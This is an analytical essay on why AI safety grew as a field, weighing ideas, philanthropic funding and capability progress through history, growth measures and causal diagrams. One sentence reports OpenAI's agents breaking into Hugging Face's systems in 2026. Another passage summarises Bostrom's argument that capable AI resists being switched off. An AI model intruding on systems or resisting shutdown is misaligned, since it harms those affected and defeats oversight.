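# Ideas, money and capability progress: how to tell what caused AI safety's growth

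## AI safety's growth and three explanations of it

AI safety is research and policy work meant to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing severe harm. The research includes making systems behave as their designers intend, which researchers call alignment, and working out what goes on inside a trained model. The policy work includes deciding who should inspect a powerful model before its release. The possible harms range from AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks to people losing control of systems more capable than themselves.

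AI safety has no agreed boundary. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023), an academic history, covers only "AI existential safety", the prevention of AI risks on the scale of human extinction or worse. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, by Campos and Schiff, covers the people and organisations that try to reduce extreme AI risks through private philanthropy. Campos and Schiff distinguish this community from AI ethics, which focuses mainly on bias, transparency and the distribution of power, but they acknowledge that the two overlap. An estimate of the field's size is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which boundary its author used.

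By any of these boundaries, a handful of people did this work around 2000 and a whole research field does it now. People who explain the change usually point to ideas, money or the progress of AI itself. Ideas here means the arguments and concepts about risk from advanced AI, together with the people and texts that spread them. Money means philanthropic funding of AI safety, and excludes what companies and governments spend. Capability progress means growth in what AI systems can do, as people saw it at the time. Perception matters because a breakthrough cannot have changed many careers if nobody outside one laboratory noticed it, and a demonstration that amazed the public could change many even if specialists were unimpressed.

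### What happened between 2000 and 2026

People worried about the dangers of AI before AI safety was a field. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could design still better machines. He called it the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. No organisation formed around that condition until 2000, when Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in California, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its first aim was to build a superintelligent system and make it friendly. It later became more concerned with the dangers. Campos and Schiff date this change to 2005, but Burden finds the date unclear. A small group of private donors funded the institute.

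AI changed sharply in 2012. Neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting large sets of numbers, had existed for decades, but researchers finally had the hardware to build them with many layers and train them on enough data. This approach is called deep learning. Within a few years, these systems recognised images well, played most Atari games at human level and beat a world champion at Go.

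In July 2014, as this was speeding up, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which collected the arguments of the previous decade. Its case relies largely on two of them: that a system can be highly intelligent and have almost any goal, and that almost any goal gives such a system a reason to acquire resources and resist being switched off. The book became a bestseller. The chronology in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (Pueyo, 2018) dates Elon Musk's first prominent warning to October 2014 and a similar one from Bill Gates to January 2015.

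Also in January 2015, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit less than a year old, held a conference on AI's future in Puerto Rico. Many AI researchers then signed an open letter, and Musk gave $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that gives away the Facebook fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, described the resulting grants as the first to explicitly seek out mainstream academic work on the subject. Nearly 300 teams applied. The institute funded 37 projects, and Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 because it thought good proposals would otherwise go unfunded.

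On 6 May 2016 the foundation's head announced that it would make risks from advanced AI a major priority that year (Karnofsky 2016). By 2023 it had granted $330 million in the area, according to Campos and Schiff, and had become the field's main funder.

In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model trained to predict the next word in a vast body of text. Earlier models usually needed separate training for each task, but GPT-3 could do sums, summarise, answer questions and write passable verse from a written instruction and perhaps a few examples. People who followed AI closely took notice, but few others did.

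In November 2022, FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, collapsed, along with a charitable fund that had begun making AI safety grants that year. At the end of the month, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which gave the general public its first experience of a capable language model. AI safety lost a source of money just as AI became widely visible, so the month is useful for separating the effects of funding from those of capability progress.

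Public statements followed in spring 2023. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Kahn's *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (2023) reported the early count a week later, and the total eventually passed 31,000. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, left Google, citing his growing concern about AI. A one-sentence statement published on 30 May begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Its signatories included Hinton, his fellow Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (Center for AI Safety, *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023).

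By 2026 the field had institutions that a company in trouble could call on. When OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, in July of that year, OpenAI brought in two outside groups to investigate, one of which was the nonprofit Redwood Research. TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026) traces Redwood's funding to a grant of about $36.6 million from Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Far larger sums may follow. Anthropic, an AI company founded by former OpenAI staff, has since listed on the stock market at a value of $1.5 trillion, and KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* values the founders' pledge to give away 80% of their shares at $112 billion. The pledge is for charity in general, and no one knows how much of it will reach AI safety.

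### Three explanations

The case for ideas begins with the order of events. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and a few others had worked out the main arguments before deep learning took off and before any large foundation took an interest, so neither grants nor impressive machines can explain where the arguments came from. Many people who watched a program beat a Go champion saw only a very good Go program. To see it as a warning, they had to already hold something like Bostrom's argument. Donors needed the argument too. Musk and Moskovitz could have spent their money on anything, and somebody had to persuade them that AI safety was a cause at all, so the funding itself resulted from persuasion. The field's vocabulary also shows the influence of these early ideas. Researchers and officials still talk of "alignment" and "corrigibility" (the property of letting operators correct a system or shut it down),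 terms that Campos and Schiff trace to the emphasis of MIRI and Bostrom's institute at Oxford.

Someone who credits money would reply that people persuaded of the risk still need salaries. Anyone who concluded in 2010 that AI might end in catastrophe had almost nowhere to work on the problem. No customer was going to pay for protection against a danger decades away, and academic careers rewarded other work. Karnofsky observed in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* in 2016 that the AI research world gave its members little incentive to engage with such risks. Years before ChatGPT, donors began paying for fellowships, conferences, training for young researchers and new organisations. The nearly 300 applications of 2015 suggest that willing people were already there and short of funds. On this view, if donors had waited until everyone was worried, there would have been hardly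 any trained researchers when alarm spread in 2023 and no organisations to hire them, and the field as we know it would not exist.

Those who credit capability progress can point to how long the arguments had little effect. Good's paper appeared in 1965 and Yudkowsky's institute opened in 2000, yet more than a decade later the field was still tiny. They argue that it grew because AI improved. Bostrom's book came out when deep learning was already in the news. Learning systems also gave researchers something to experiment on, and Burden dates the shift from mostly theoretical to empirical work to these years. New talent and official attention arrived in a rush after ChatGPT. Hinton and Bengio could have read the arguments years earlier, but they did not put their names to the warnings until 2023. On this account, donors were reacting to the same news somewhat sooner than everyone else, and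 if they had kept their money, universities, companies and governments would have stepped in once the systems became good enough to frighten them.

### Why the three are hard to pull apart

These explanations do not exclude one another, which makes them hard to tell apart. In April 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen wrote in the Marginal Revolution post *EA, AI, and the rationality community* that interest in funding AI safety cannot be separated from AI progress: "No progress, no real interest in safety issues." Cowen supports such funding, so he was not mocking the donors.

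Cowen's remark would be too strong without the word "real", because the Singularity Institute had a few small donors years before deep learning worked. He claims only that progress was *necessary*, so money could still have mattered a great deal. If progress brought in the donors and their money then built the field, both were important.

Progress in AI capabilities may have increased both the funding for AI safety and the number of researchers. Suppose a startling new model prompts a foundation to double its AI safety grants and, in the same month, prompts two hundred doctoral students to switch to the field. Over the next two years, grants and researchers rise together. But the students decided to switch before any grant reached them, and most might have found a supervisor or a company job without one. Statisticians call a common cause like the new model a confounder. A chart of researchers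 against grants would slope upwards in this case, just as it would if the grants had caused all the growth.

Ideas about the danger of AI probably also contributed to the progress that later made so many people take the danger seriously. Two members of the LessWrong forum thought that their community and its ideas about alignment had played a substantial part in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Responding to their comment, Cowen accepted that the influence was remarkable and added that ideas often lie behind technology. For example, Campos and Schiff report that Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, then MIRI's main donor, who became the company's first investor.

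By 2026, capability progress was also making donors rich, a link that Cowen's remark does not cover. The same advance in AI could now alarm a researcher, persuade a donor and add to that donor's wealth. TNW reports a projection that puts the philanthropic assets of the OpenAI Foundation and of Anthropic's founders and staff at roughly $370 billion. Paying out a tenth of that annually would mean about $37 billion a year in new giving to all causes.

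It can be hard to tell what caused even a single gift. In Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015), which reprints the announcement, Musk says he gave the money because leading AI researchers were calling safety important. That suggests ideas were the cause, but the announcement also cites steady progress in AI research, and the researchers may have signed their letter because of what they were seeing in their own laboratories. Pueyo also mentions a less flattering explanation, that Musk wanted to head off public hostility to AI.

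### What hangs on the answer

Knowing what caused the field's growth would help most directly in judging past grants. When Open Philanthropy explained its 2015 contribution to the Future of Life Institute's programme, it said the extra projects were very unlikely to have got money from that programme otherwise, but that it was "relatively likely" some would have found it elsewhere. If capability progress was about to draw researchers in anyway, early grants like this one brought the field's growth forward by a few years, but if a lack of money was holding the field back, they caused much of that growth.

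The same reasoning determines how much blame a donor deserves. Open Philanthropy also gave OpenAI $30 million. Campos and Schiff report that critics think the grant sped up dangerous technology, while defenders reply that OpenAI would have raised the money from somebody else. Anyone who accepts that defence should consider whether it also applies to the foundation's safety grants. A reasonable reply is that a safety nonprofit in 2016 had far fewer alternative funders than OpenAI did, but anyone who makes that argument has to show it case by case.

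How the field would fare in a downturn also depends on what has sustained it. TNW infers that the budget for independent scrutiny of AI now rises and falls with the share prices of AI companies, so a crash would shrink it. If money has sustained the field, people will leave when the grants stop. If capability progress has, a long stall in AI would drive people away even if foundations still had plenty of money. People convinced by the ideas might stay through both, as a few did in the 2000s, when there was little money and little visible progress. But a crash in AI shares would probably coincide with disappointment about AI, so it may well not show which explanation is right.

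Histories of AI safety emphasize different causes of its growth. Burden writes that the publicity around *Superintelligence* "may have contributed" to the surge in research and funding, and later credits the book and deep learning jointly with attracting talent and money, without saying how much each contributed. Campos and Schiff, whose subject is philanthropy, find the effect of Open Philanthropy's funding "difficult to overstate". Every sentence in both accounts could be accurate, and readers could still come away with quite different beliefs about what built the field. People who hope to start a field around another neglected risk read such histories for guidance, and which one they read may affect whether they spend their first years writing or fundraising.

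## Choosing what counts as growth

Histories of AI safety disagree partly because they explain different things. "AI safety grew" might mean that more people do it for a living, that more papers come out, or that donors spend more on it. These measures rose at very different rates. Between 2022 and 2025, the number of people working in the field less than tripled by one estimate, while the number of safety papers at three large conferences rose more than fifteenfold. The measures may also have different causes, so anyone explaining the growth has to say which they mean.

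### Counting people

The headcount uses full-time equivalents, so two people who each spend half their week on AI safety count as one. On this measure, the field had about 400 people in 2022, with 300 in technical research and 100 in policy, strategy and similar work. A 2025 update found about 1,100, with 600 in technical research and 500 in the other group. Technical staff had doubled and the rest had grown fivefold, so the growth rate depends on which group you count.

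The compiler searched for organisations, partly with an AI research tool, then looked at each one's team page, staff LinkedIn profiles and published work, and guessed how many people there did safety work. Insiders soon found mistakes. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI estimated that it had about 18 technical staff, but the list had 10. Someone at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which was listed with 25 people, thought perhaps a quarter of its work counted as safety work. The list also included one organisation twice and omitted many Chinese groups.

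Comparing the two years is harder still, because the method changed between them. In 2022 the compiler assumed that each organisation had started with one person and grown steadily to its current size, but in 2025 that each had always been its current size. The 2025 series therefore lists 30 technical safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, although the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) puts its team at three or four at the end of 2016. Errors like this make the early field look too big and its growth too slow, so the 2025 series' figure of 21% annual growth in technical staff is probably an underestimate.

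The 2025 list also includes organisations that the first one missed. Adding up its entries for organisations founded by 2022 gives about 700 people for that year instead of 400, which would make growth since then 1.6 times instead of 2.75 times. The 1.6 figure must be too low, since many of these organisations have hired since 2022, but some of the increase from 400 to 1,100 clearly comes from better searching. A separate estimate of how many people were working to reduce existential risk from AI in 2022 had a 90% confidence interval of 100 to 1,500, which is wider than the whole increase from 400 to 1,100.

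### Counting papers

Papers are easier to count, because conferences publish lists of what they accept. One study covers all 55,794 papers accepted from 2019 to mid-2026 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine learning conferences. A language model used each paper's title and abstract to classify it as AI safety (work on the most advanced systems and on misaligned ones), truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. It classified 2,328 papers as AI safety.

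| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The 2026 row leaves out NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place, so the count of 999 will rise. The share is fairer to compare with earlier years because the three conferences have similar proportions of safety papers.

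The study misses the large share of safety work that appears as workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts. Its compilers say their figures measure how far AI safety has entered mainstream AI research, not the size of the whole field. They also found the border between safety and neighbouring classes unclear, and they did not try to score how much each paper bears on extreme risks. Each paper counts equally, whether it offers a minor trick for blocking one kind of misuse or a new research programme.

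A second count found nearly the same curve. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences, in order to measure how often safety research deals with racial harm. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 160 in 2023, 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5% of the total to 6.4%. A model from another developer repeated the first sorting on a sample, and the two models agreed for 98% of papers on whether to keep them as possible safety or ethics research. A human then reviewed the disagreements. Most such counts are checked less thoroughly. But the two studies share three conferences, a family of language models (DeepSeek's) and much of their definition of safety, so their agreement is stronger evidence that the method gives stable answers than that it counts the right papers as safety research.

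Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, define safety more broadly than Silva does. They include work on making models robust to unfamiliar data, whether or not the model is powerful enough to be dangerous. To find papers, they searched titles and abstracts for keywords and then had a language model judge the matches. Silva found 1,882 of the papers they classified as safety in her own collection, and only 27% of those met her definition. Most of the others were reliability research or ordinary machine learning.

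The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that tracks research worldwide, uses a broader definition. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* includes work on fairness, gender bias and data poisoning (planting harmful examples in training data). With a definition this broad, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counts about 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023, and warns that the model that selected them sometimes includes papers that do not belong.

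The broad count shows much slower growth. According to ETO, safety articles roughly quadrupled from 2017 to 2022 (up 313%), while all AI articles a little more than doubled (up 132%), so safety's share of AI articles grew by a factor of less than two. At the three conferences, safety's share tripled from 2019 to 2022 and then rose another sixfold by 2025.

Broad and narrow definitions can also point to different causes. In *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) searched publication databases for topics that included explainability, fairness and privacy, and found strong growth from 2015. Explainability contributed the most, and they attributed the growth mainly to near-term uses in areas such as transport and medicine. A hospital would want a diagnostic program to give its reasons even without Bostrom's book or Moskovitz's money. The topics closest to the older worries about powerful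 AI, such as whether a system will let people interrupt it, got much less attention.

### Counting money

The spending series starts with estimates from the Centre for Effective Altruism, which put the field's total spending at $1.75 million in 2014, $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016, and forecast $10.5 million for 2017. These figures include company research teams, at roughly $300,000 per researcher, so they are not purely philanthropic. They can also rise without anyone joining the field. Several researchers left nonprofits for DeepMind and OpenAI in those years, and the centre estimated that such a move could multiply the cost of a modestly funded researcher by about ten.

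Later figures come from grant records. Donors in the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct charity to where it does the most good, gave about $40 million to AI safety in 2019. In 2022 Open Philanthropy gave about $73 million and the FTX fund gave about $32 million before it collapsed, though some of the FTX money may never have arrived. Two smaller funds brought that year's total to around $117 million. For 2023, the Longterm Wiki, an online reference whose claims are checked by language models, lists only about $46 million from Open Philanthropy.

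The sums then became much larger. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and building the field. The foundation expected to pass $1 billion in 2026 and committed $352 million in August alone. The main funders' totals add up to roughly $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion expected for 2026, though some money is counted twice because one fund gives through another.

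Joining these figures into one line from 2014 to 2026 would mix money spent in a year with money awarded or promised that year. For example, a five-year grant of $11 million to the Center for Human-Compatible AI is recorded entirely under 2021. A few such grants can make a funder's giving appear to rise and then fall sharply while the people it supports notice no change. The apparent fall from $73 million to $46 million may therefore mean little, and comparing it with that year's papers could easily suggest a false pattern.

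### Comparing 2022 with 2025

For all their faults, the measures can be set side by side for one period.

| Measure | 2022 | 2025 | Times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, full-time equivalents | 400 | 1,100 | 2.75 |
| Safety papers at three conferences | 48 | 744 | 15.5 |
| All accepted papers at the same conferences | 4,998 | 12,249 | 2.5 |
| Grants or commitments by the largest funder | $73 million | $351 million | 4.8 |

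Part of the rise in safety papers comes from the conferences getting bigger. If safety had kept its 2022 share of papers, the number of safety papers would have grown about 2.5 times. Its share also grew 6.3 times, making the total increase 15.5 times. AI research began expanding long before 2022. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) found ten times as many papers at five leading conferences in 2024 as in 2014. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026), which covers a slightly different set of five, shows the growth speeding up from 2022 but does not examine its causes.

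Safety's share of all AI papers is the right measure for asking why safety grew faster than the rest of AI, because it removes the general boom in AI research. The count is better for asking why there are so many safety papers, since the boom may be part of the explanation. If capability progress drew thousands of people into AI research and some of them moved into safety, then capability progress helped the field grow, and dividing by all papers would remove that effect.

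That still leaves a gap between 2.75 times as many people and 15.5 times as many papers. Safety researchers probably didn't become more than five times as productive in three years. Part-time work is a more likely explanation. A professor who writes one safety paper among ten others adds a whole paper to one count and perhaps a tenth of a person to the other, if the headcount includes that university at all. Roytburg and Miller found 20,690 authors in their collection of safety and ethics papers, but only 22% had written more than one of the papers. The headcount also leaves out company and university researchers who work on safety outside a recognised safety group, and most of the growth in papers has come from people with no visible tie to such a group or its funders.

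Some of the new papers may be old work under a new name. Under Silva's rules, research on fooling a narrow image-recognition model counts as reliability research, while research on fooling a language model counts as safety. Both rules are reasonable, but they mean that a researcher who attacked image classifiers in 2019 and chatbots in 2025 has moved into AI safety without necessarily changing their mind about anything. Authors who notice that safety is in fashion may also put the word in their abstracts, which the classifier uses to label papers. People who used to post their safety research on a blog can also be counted as new when they start submitting it to conferences. Juric and colleagues noted in 2020 that much interesting work was appearing only on blogs and in the comments under them.

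A loose classifier is the most obvious possible source of false growth, but its error rate would have to rise over time. Suppose the language model had wrongly let in 0.5% of all accepted papers every year. That would be about 25 of the 48 safety papers in 2022 and 61 of the 744 in 2025. Without them, safety papers would have grown about thirtyfold instead of fifteenfold, so a steady error would have hidden some of the growth. The error rate could have risen if the model tends to label any paper about chatbots as safety. Silva's two rounds of sorting offer a partial check. The second was much stricter and removed nearly a third of the safety candidates, but the curve kept its shape.

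My best guess would put most weight on part-time entrants and people the headcount misses, with relabelling as a smaller contributor.

### Whether, when and in what shape

Even after someone has chosen a measure, "why did it grow?" can mean "why did the field grow at all?", "why did it grow when it did?" or "why did it take the shape it has?" A cause can explain one of these well and another poorly.

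Ideas explain well why the field exists at all, since somebody had to describe the danger first. But the main arguments were in print by 2014, so they cannot by themselves explain why the number of safety papers at the three conferences rose from 101 in 2023 to 370 in 2024. Something else must have changed, even if it was only the number of people ready to listen to those arguments.

The release of ChatGPT fits the date of that jump, since a researcher who switched subjects in early 2023 would have had papers coming out over the following year or so. The release does less to explain which topics safety researchers chose. People alarmed by a fluent chatbot could have worked on fraud, cheating in schools or lost jobs, and many did. Their alarm does not explain why interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained model, became the largest area of safety research.

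Funding can explain which kinds of AI safety work grew without explaining why people became interested in the field. According to the Centre for Effective Altruism, the Future of Life Institute's grants set off growth in small technical projects in 2016, while budgets for work on AI strategy grew by only about 20%. The donors' choices help to explain why the field leaned towards technical research that year. But the awards cannot explain the interest of the many teams that applied and got nothing, although the prospect of a grant may have attracted some of them.

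When growth began depends on the measure. The number of papers rose sharply in 2024, but about two dozen of the roughly 70 technical organisations on the 2025 list were founded in 2021 or 2022. ChatGPT, released on 30 November 2022, could plausibly have caused the surge in papers, but it came too late to explain the founding of nearly all of those organisations. GPT-3 was released in 2020, early enough to be a possible cause.

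### Signs of a badly chosen outcome

A measure of growth is suspect if it already includes the proposed cause. If growth means more philanthropic spending, then money explains it by definition. Counting staff at AI safety organisations has a milder version of the problem, because many of those organisations depend on grants, and the count is most likely to miss people employed by companies and universities. Counting papers at machine learning conferences has the opposite bias, towards people who already worked on AI and had watched it improve. Analysts can introduce such biases deliberately, by picking a measure that suits their favoured cause, or accidentally, by using whatever data is available.

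Another warning sign is a result that depends on a few cases. The conference study found more than a hundred times as many safety papers in 2026 as in 2019, but it counted only nine in 2019. If the classifier missed another nine that year, the increase falls to about 55 times. An attribution that holds only for the hundredfold increase mostly explains why the 2019 count was so small. The growth since 2022 is more reliable, and the change in share between 2023 and 2025 is more reliable again because it is based on hundreds of papers.

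An outcome can also be too broad to distinguish between the proposed causes. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) reports growing numbers of safety publications since 2016 and assumes that the spread of deep learning is part of the reason. This modest claim may well be right, but by 2016 Bostrom's book had been out for two years, Musk's grants had reached their recipients, and a program had beaten a champion at Go. Someone who favored any of the three explanations would therefore have expected the total to start rising that year.

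## Drawing how the causes act on one another

After choosing an outcome, such as the number of people who work on AI safety, an analyst has to set out what affects what. A causal diagram does this with names joined by arrows, and the hard part of drawing one is deciding which arrows to leave out.

### Reading a causal diagram

An arrow from money to researchers means that a change in money alone would change the number of researchers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains this with an imagined intervention, in which something from outside sets the cause to a chosen value, overriding whatever normally determines it, while everything else works as before. In AI safety, an example would be a donor who doubles her grants because she won a lottery, not because a new model frightened her. If the field then gains researchers it would otherwise have lacked, the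 arrow belongs in the diagram.

Bulbulia points out in *Methods in Causal Inference Part 1* that a missing arrow is also a claim. Leaving out the arrow from researchers to money, for example, assumes that donors would have given the same sums however few people were ready to use them. That is hard to believe of 2015, when promising proposals led Open Philanthropy to give more.

*Causal Diagrams* (Greenland and Pearl, 2017) gives the standard definitions. A mediator lies on a path that follows the arrows from a cause to its effect, as money does in "capability progress → money → researchers". A confounder, in the simplest case, is a common cause of two variables, as capability progress is in "money ← capability progress → researchers". The paper also applies the term to anything else on an open path that links two variables through a common cause. Both examples can come from the same diagram,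 so the labels depend on the question. Money is a mediator when we ask how capability progress affected the number of researchers, but capability progress is a confounder when we ask how money affected it.

A back-door path starts with an arrow pointing *into* the supposed cause and ends at the effect. It can make the two move together even if neither affects the other. An analyst can close the path by holding a confounder fixed, for instance by comparing only years in which AI improved equally fast. The back-door criterion is a rule for choosing which variables to hold fixed when estimating an effect. Together they must close every back-door path, and the supposed cause must not affect any of them.

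*A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2020) uses a series of small diagrams to show that adding a variable to an analysis can make the answer better or worse. Holding a common cause fixed removes a bias, but holding a mediator fixed removes part of the effect that the analyst wanted to measure.

Another trap is the collider, a variable that two arrows point to. It blocks the path between its causes unless someone holds it fixed. Suppose that arguments about risk convince half of all AI researchers, that new systems alarm half of them, that the two reactions are unrelated, and that anyone who has either reaction joins the field. Among those who join, everyone the arguments didn't convince was alarmed by the systems, but only half of those they did convince were. In a survey of AI safety researchers, having one reaction would therefore seem to make the other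 less likely, only because the survey left out the quarter of AI researchers who had neither.

### The arrows, one by one

It helps to name two steps between the causes and the outcome. Donor conviction is a funder's belief that AI risk deserves large grants. Researcher persuasion occurs when a researcher becomes convinced that AI safety is worth working on.

An arrow runs from capability progress to donor conviction if donors who already knew the arguments would have been less likely to make large grants without that progress. Evidence for this arrow has to come mainly from what donors wrote and did at the time. Donor wealth needs its own place in the diagram because rising AI share prices can bring in money without changing anyone's beliefs.

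Capability progress also acts on researcher persuasion, and here the evidence comes from researchers' testimony and the timing of their moves. Many of them see new results in their own laboratories before the public does. Together with the donor arrow, this one creates the back-door path that causes most of the trouble:

money ← donor conviction ← capability progress → researcher persuasion → researchers

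Ideas act on donors and researchers too, which creates a second back-door path of the same form. A diagram gives each cause its own arrow but cannot show whether one cause's effect depends on another. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a gas grill whose flame equals the gas level multiplied by the igniter (1 if pressed, 0 if not). Gas and igniter each have an arrow to the flame, and the diagram would look the same if their effects were added instead. If a program's victory at Go worried only people who knew Bostrom's argument, ideas and capability progress interacted in the same way as gas and igniter.

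Money affects the number of researchers by paying their salaries. It can also help persuade researchers, because donors pay for conferences and training programmes where people change their minds. And it supports people who develop further ideas. Even the arguments that came before the large foundations depended partly on Yudkowsky's few early donors.

Finally, some arrows may run back to capability progress. In the LessWrong comment that Cowen quoted on Marginal Revolution, the two members wrote that their community's part in founding the leading laboratories felt like "a quite large counterfactual effect on AI timelines", though they were also quite uncertain. Cowen argued that talk of existential risk also has a political effect, because it moves AI into the hands of the national security establishment, and he called the people who raise it "de facto the greatest accelerationists". Money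 may have had a similar effect through Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI. Judging whether the same progress would have come anyway requires imagining the history without these causes.

Bulbulia advises researchers who disagree about a diagram to draw several and analyse each. This may settle less than hoped for AI safety. People who credit ideas, money or capability progress could probably all accept the arrows above and disagree only about how strong each effect is, which the arrows don't show.

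### Taking the loop apart by year

With the backward arrows added, the diagram contains a cycle. Capability progress convinces donors to give money, and some of that money speeds up capability progress. The standard causal diagram is a directed *acyclic* graph, so no variable may be its own ancestor.

Reisach, Weichwald and colleagues (2025), in *The Case for Time in Causal DAGs*, trace such circles to names that cover more than one moment. For example, a headache at noon leads someone to take aspirin at one o'clock, which affects the headache at two. This is a chain, but it looks like a circle if the times are left out, because "headache" and "aspirin" then seem to cause each other. "Money" similarly covers two decades of grants. The remedy is to split it into money in 2015, money in 2016 and so on, and to split everything else in the same way.

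| Cause in a given year | Acts in the same year on | Acts in later years on |
|---|---|---|
| Capability progress | Donor conviction, donor wealth, researcher persuasion | |
| Ideas | Donor conviction, researcher persuasion | Capability progress |
| Donor conviction, donor wealth | Money | |
| Researcher persuasion | Researchers | |
| Money | | Researchers, researcher persuasion, ideas, capability progress |
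| Researchers | | Money, ideas |

Each quantity also affects its own value in the following year. The diagram now has no circles, because every loop passes into a later year. *Physics-constrained differentiable causal discovery of constitutive mechanisms through boundary value problems* (2026) applies the same rule in mechanics, where damage and stress drive each other, and allows feedback as long as every loop contains at least one time lag. The table's division into same-year and later effects is an assumption. If a donor reacted to a new model in March and a laboratory had spent the grant on a better model by December, both arrows would fall in one year and the circle would return. Monthly data might remove the circle, but many records of AI safety grants include only the year of the award.

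The choice of period can reverse the apparent direction of an effect. Reisach and colleagues imagine that bad sleep makes people drink more coffee over a short period, while over a longer one the coffee also affects their sleep. Analyzing the short period would show sleep affecting coffee drinking, while analyzing the long one would show the reverse. Similarly, someone who studies the months after ChatGPT's release may find that capability progress affects money, while someone who studies a whole decade may find that money affects capability progress. Events before the chosen period can also be hidden confounders. The conference counts of safety papers begin in 2019, five years after the publication of *Superintelligence*, whose readers included both future donors and future researchers.

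Feedback also makes it unclear which variables to hold fixed. *Causal estimation of time-varying treatments in observational studies* describes the same problem in medicine. Before 2016, doctors started HIV treatment only once a patient's count of certain immune cells (CD4) had fallen below a threshold, and successful treatment then raised the count. The count was therefore both a result of earlier treatment and a reason for later treatment. Similarly, the size of the AI safety field in 2018 was partly a result of the 2015 grants and probably influenced the 2019 grants. Holding that size fixed hides some of the effect of the 2015 grants, but letting it vary allows it to confound the effect of the 2019 grants.

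Statisticians use g-methods for this. One of them, which the *gfoRmula* software package implements, estimates outcomes under a sequence of treatments. But these methods rely on data from many patients whose treatment took different courses, and there is only one history of AI safety.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Two equations are enough to show how badly a chart of researchers against grants can mislead. Let C be capability progress, M money and R the number of researchers, each in convenient units:

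M = aC + u

R = bM + cC + v

Here *a* is the effect of capability progress on money, *b* is money's true effect on researchers, and *c* is the effect of capability progress on researchers by routes other than money. *u* and *v* stand for everything else that affects money and researchers, respectively, and are independent of each other and of C.

An analyst who has figures only for money and researchers fits a straight line through them. Its slope is the covariance of M and R (a measure of how far they move together) divided by the variance of M (a measure of how much M moves). Replacing R by the right-hand side of its equation gives

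Cov(M, R) = b·Var(M) + c·Cov(M, C) + Cov(M, v)

The last term is zero, because *v* is unrelated to anything that moves money. Money moves with capability progress only through *a*, so Cov(M, C) = a·Var(C). And since C and *u* are independent, Var(M) = a²Var(C) + Var(u). Dividing by Var(M) gives the slope:

slope = b + ca·Var(C) / (a²Var(C) + Var(u))

The first term is what the analyst wanted. The second comes from the back-door path and is zero only if one of the path's two arrows, *a* or *c*, has zero strength.

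Let a = 1, b = 0.2, c = 0.8, Var(C) = 1 and Var(u) = 0.25. The slope is 0.2 + 0.8/1.25 = 0.84, about four times money's true effect. A foundation that trusted the chart would expect an extra unit of money to bring 0.84 units of researchers, but would get only 0.2. If money had no effect, the slope would still be 0.64. More data would not help, because the formula already assumes unlimited data and no measurement error.

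The estimate would be more accurate if funding varied more for reasons unrelated to the other causes. Raising Var(u), the variance of that independent movement, from 0.25 to 4 lowers the slope to 0.36, much closer to the true value. A donor's bankruptcy can therefore be more informative than ten years of steadily rising grants.

An analyst who also has figures for capability progress can include them, and the regression then gives 0.2 for money and 0.8 for capability progress. The figure for money is now right. But it would be a mistake to read 0.8 as everything that capability progress did. Putting the first equation into the second gives

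R = (c + ab)C + bu + v

so the total effect of capability progress is 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0. The missing 0.2 reached researchers through money, which the regression held fixed.

That error is small only because money has a small effect in this example. Swapping the values of b and c, so that money's effect is 0.8 and the direct effect of capability progress is 0.2, makes the error large.

| | Money does little | Money does a lot |
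|---|---|---|
| True effect of money | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Slope of researchers on money alone | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| Figure for capability progress, money held fixed | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Total effect of capability progress | 1.0 | 1.0 |

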